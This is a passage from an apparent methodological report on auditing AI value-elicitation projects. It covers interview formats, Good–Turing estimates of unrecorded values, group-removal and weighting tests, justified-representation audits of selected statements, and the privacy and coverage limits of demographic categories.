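Guven and colleagues made the last of these comparisons with 41 university students, who all typed in English. The AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65% more text per interview. The coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only people interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total, and the quality scores exclude these skips. An auditor should count both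 skipped questions and people who quit the interview, because a format can produce excellent answers from the people who persist even if it gets none from the others.

For coverage, a format's average effect matters less than whether it narrows the gap between groups. Suppose 85% of graduates leave a usable record when they type and 90% when they speak, compared with 60% and 80% of non-graduates. Speech then reduces the gap from 25 points to 10. With 200 people in each of the four combinations of education and format, the margin of error on that 15-point improvement is about 11 points. With 50 in each, it is about 22 points, too large to distinguish the improvement from chance.

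Wuttke and colleagues' comparison of voice and text and the experiments on moral dilemmas in a foreign language show that randomised comparisons are practical. None of them tested whether the effect differs between people with more and less schooling, which an audit of this kind needs to do. A randomised comparison also can't show which version of an answer is right. If bilingual people stress duty more in one language than in the other, the comparison shows that language affects their answers, but researchers still have to ask them which answer they stand by.

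### Values that nobody has mentioned yet

Even a perfect record contains only the values people happened to mention. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives an estimate of how much is still missing. As *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) sets out, it needs only two counts:

coverage = 1 − (number of values mentioned once / number of all mentions)

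If one group's interviews contain 500 mentions of values, and 25 values come up only once, the estimated coverage is 95%. If a second group's interviews contain 60 mentions, and 24 values come up only once, it is 60%. These are shares of mentions, so the next value mentioned by someone in the second group has about a 40% chance of being new to the record. The first group may still have dozens of unrecorded values if they are rare enough to make up only 5% of mentions together.

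The formula works because a mention picked at random can be treated as the last to arrive. It would have been new only if nobody else had mentioned that value, and the chance of picking such a mention is the number of values mentioned once divided by the number of all mentions. If each value has its own probability p of being the next one mentioned, the chance that mention n + 1 is new equals the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ over all values. *Forking* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models learn, shows that this sum equals the expected number of values mentioned once in n + 1 mentions, divided by n + 1.

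This reasoning assumes that mentions are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed. Neither assumption fully holds in interviews. If one person brings up honesty five times, counting every mention would make honesty look well covered, so a project should count each value once per person. Thirty people recruited through one church will repeat each other's values, which makes coverage of the wider group look too high. Changing the questions halfway through changes the probabilities.

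The estimate depends even more on how finely coders divide values. If they sort everything into nine broad categories, no category will be mentioned only once, and estimated coverage will be 100%. *Big Meaning* (2025) found a similar effect when coding documents: broad themes levelled off while new codes kept appearing. An AI that files every unusual value under a familiar heading would raise the coverage estimate by losing the values the estimate is meant to reveal. Blind coding should therefore come before estimating coverage.

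Coverage also tends to be lower in any group with few mentions, and the smaller group's 60% is uncertain by at least 12 points either way. To compare the groups fairly, the auditor can repeatedly draw 60 mentions at random from the larger group's 500. If coverage in those draws is also about 60%, the smaller group mainly needs more interviews. If it is 85%, the smaller group's values may be more varied, or its coders may be dividing them into finer categories.

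AI researchers already use Good–Turing estimates for other purposes, such as choosing varied examples for a model's prompt (*UCS*, 2026). Using them to judge how well a project has covered each group's values remains a proposal. In rating tasks, where participants don't name values, the auditor can instead check the answers participants are given to rate. Zhang and colleagues did this by counting how often a set of four answers included a traditional one.

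### Removing a group and running the analysis again

After checking the records, an auditor can test whether they affected the results. The simplest way is to remove one group's records, rerun the whole analysis and see what changes.

Suppose a project selects 20 statements from the votes of 1,000 people, 60 of whom speak a particular language. Removing those 60 people's votes changes three of the statements. To find out whether three is a lot, an auditor removes the votes of 60 randomly chosen people instead, and repeats this hundreds of times with a new draw from the full 1,000. If these random removals rarely change more than one statement, the language group had a distinct effect on the result.

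If removing the group doesn't change the final list, the group may agree with everyone else, or it may have distinct values that the interviews missed or the aggregation rule discarded. To check whether the rule discarded them, the auditor can select 20 statements using only the group's votes. If this list matches the final one, the group's recorded votes agree with the majority's. If half of the statements differ, the group's distinct preferences were recorded but the rule left them out. A group whose values were never recorded will also appear to agree, which is another reason to check the records first.

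Giving a group more weight tests the opposite change. If counting each member as 1.2 people is enough to add the group's preferred statements to the list, a slightly different sample could have produced a different result. If the statements are still excluded when each member counts as five people, better recruitment alone won't get them included.

Researchers have published partial versions of this test. PRISM ranked models using only the ratings from one region at a time, and Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 people without internet access from a vaccination survey. Removing each education and language group in turn is still only a proposed routine check for AI elicitation projects.

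### Looking for groups without a statement they support

Removal tests need a list of groups to remove. An audit based on justified representation, an idea from voting theory, instead finds groups by their shared views. If a project selects k statements for n people, any group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one. The selection fails if a group at least that large all support the same omitted statement and none of them supports any selected statement.

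With 1,000 participants and 20 selected statements, the threshold is 50 people. Suppose 60 participants support a statement that AI should encourage people to keep promises to their elders, and none of them supports any of the selected statements. The selection fails the check, and the auditor can see that including the statement about elders would fix it.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) notes that this may seem a minimal requirement, since a group counts as represented if just one member supports a selected statement. It is stricter for larger groups. If 200 people share a view, any 50 of them must include someone who supports a selected statement, so at most 49 can be left with nothing they support.

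A bigger weakness is that one bland statement can be enough to pass. If everyone agrees that AI should be helpful, a selection that includes that statement passes whatever else it omits. Collective Constitutional AI would probably pass easily because it chose statements with very broad support. Balanced justified representation, one of the rules compared in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), limits the problem by assigning participants evenly among the selected statements, so that one popular statement can't represent everybody.

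Auditors can also use degrees of support instead of a simple yes or no. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 past sessions in which participants in public discussions proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chose which to ask. Four of the sessions came from forums on AI that Meta held in 2023 and 2024. For each omitted question, an algorithm looked for the largest set of participants who would all have been better served by it than by any question the moderator chose. The researchers divided the size of that set by n/k, so a result above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve a question didn't get one.

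Half of the moderators' selections failed the audit. The worst result was 2.2, from a 2023 Meta forum where the moderator chose 11 of 293 questions. Each proposed question counted as one voter, so a set of 27 was large enough to deserve a place, but a set of about 60 had none. Lists written by GPT-4o for the same session also failed narrowly, averaging 1.05. When the researchers generated 100 such lists and kept the one that did best in the audit, the result fell to 0.56. An audit can therefore be used to improve a selection as well as to judge it, and De and colleagues have built theirs into an online discussion platform.

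The main doubt about these results concerns how the researchers measured support. They had no votes on most questions, so they assumed that people would support a question to the extent that its text resembled the questions they had proposed themselves, and they couldn't check this with the participants. People who proposed nothing had no influence on the audit. Polis records real votes, but each person sees only some of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) studies how to provide justified representation when each participant votes on only a limited number of statements.

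Eliciting values for AI differs from running expert panels, and it does not yet normally include audits of this kind. The audits also protect only groups above the threshold. In the example with 1,000 participants, 40 speakers of a small language could share a value and find nothing they support in the final list, and the list could still pass.

### The limits of categories

Most of these checks depend on sorting people into groups, and the usual categories can hide the people it is most important to check for. "Finished secondary school" describes a privileged minority in one country and nearly everyone in another. A sample can include enough women, enough older people and enough villagers but still have no older women from villages. Dividing people into finer groups soon leaves some groups empty. Hadfield and Konya have 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, more than twice the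 number of people in a typical round of Global Dialogues.

A person's main language may not be the one they use with AI or in an interview. In one of the five language groups in *RealityTest*, 86% of participants gave the study's language as their main one, but only 13% used it with AI. In another group, fewer than half gave the study's language as their main one. A project that asks only for people's first language, or records only the language of the interview, would put many of these participants in a misleading group. It might be better to ask which language they would use to discuss a family problem, since they may be more able to explain their values in that language.

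### Privacy

An audit needs personal details that participants may have good reasons to withhold. A record of someone's age, village, language and religion can identify them even without a name, especially in the small groups that most concern an auditor. Collective Constitutional AI cites privacy as a reason for not breaking down votes by demographic group. One compromise is to store these details separately from the interviews, let a small team or an outside auditor link them, and publish figures only for groups above a minimum size. The auditor can still report that a group below that size had poorer records, without giving exact numbers.

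Interviews are also sensitive. Guven and colleagues ran their interviewer on a small model on their own server, partly to avoid sending students' answers to a commercial provider. Models that small may handle less common languages poorly, so a project may have to trade some accuracy for privacy. Wuttke and colleagues kept transcripts of their spoken interviews but no audio, which protects participants but prevents anyone from checking the transcripts against what people said. A project could keep audio only from people who agree, then delete the recordings after the blind coding. This would allow a check with less risk, although people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

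### People the project never reached

No analysis of a project's own data can reveal the values of people who never heard of the project. In government consultations, this group can be large. *Lost in Translation: Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI* (2025) reports that Australia received 510 comments on its AI policy, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and that none of the three governments publicised its call widely. An auditor could analyse those comments thoroughly and still learn almost nothing about the values of people who didn't comment.

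The project has to interview some of the missing people, in person and in the local language. A small number of careful interviews can show whether the list of values has an obvious gap. If one in ten members of a community would bring up a certain value, 30 interviews with randomly chosen members have a 96% chance of including at least one person who does. Thirty people are far too few to estimate how common the value is, but one clear account of a value that isn't on the list is enough to show that the list is incomplete.
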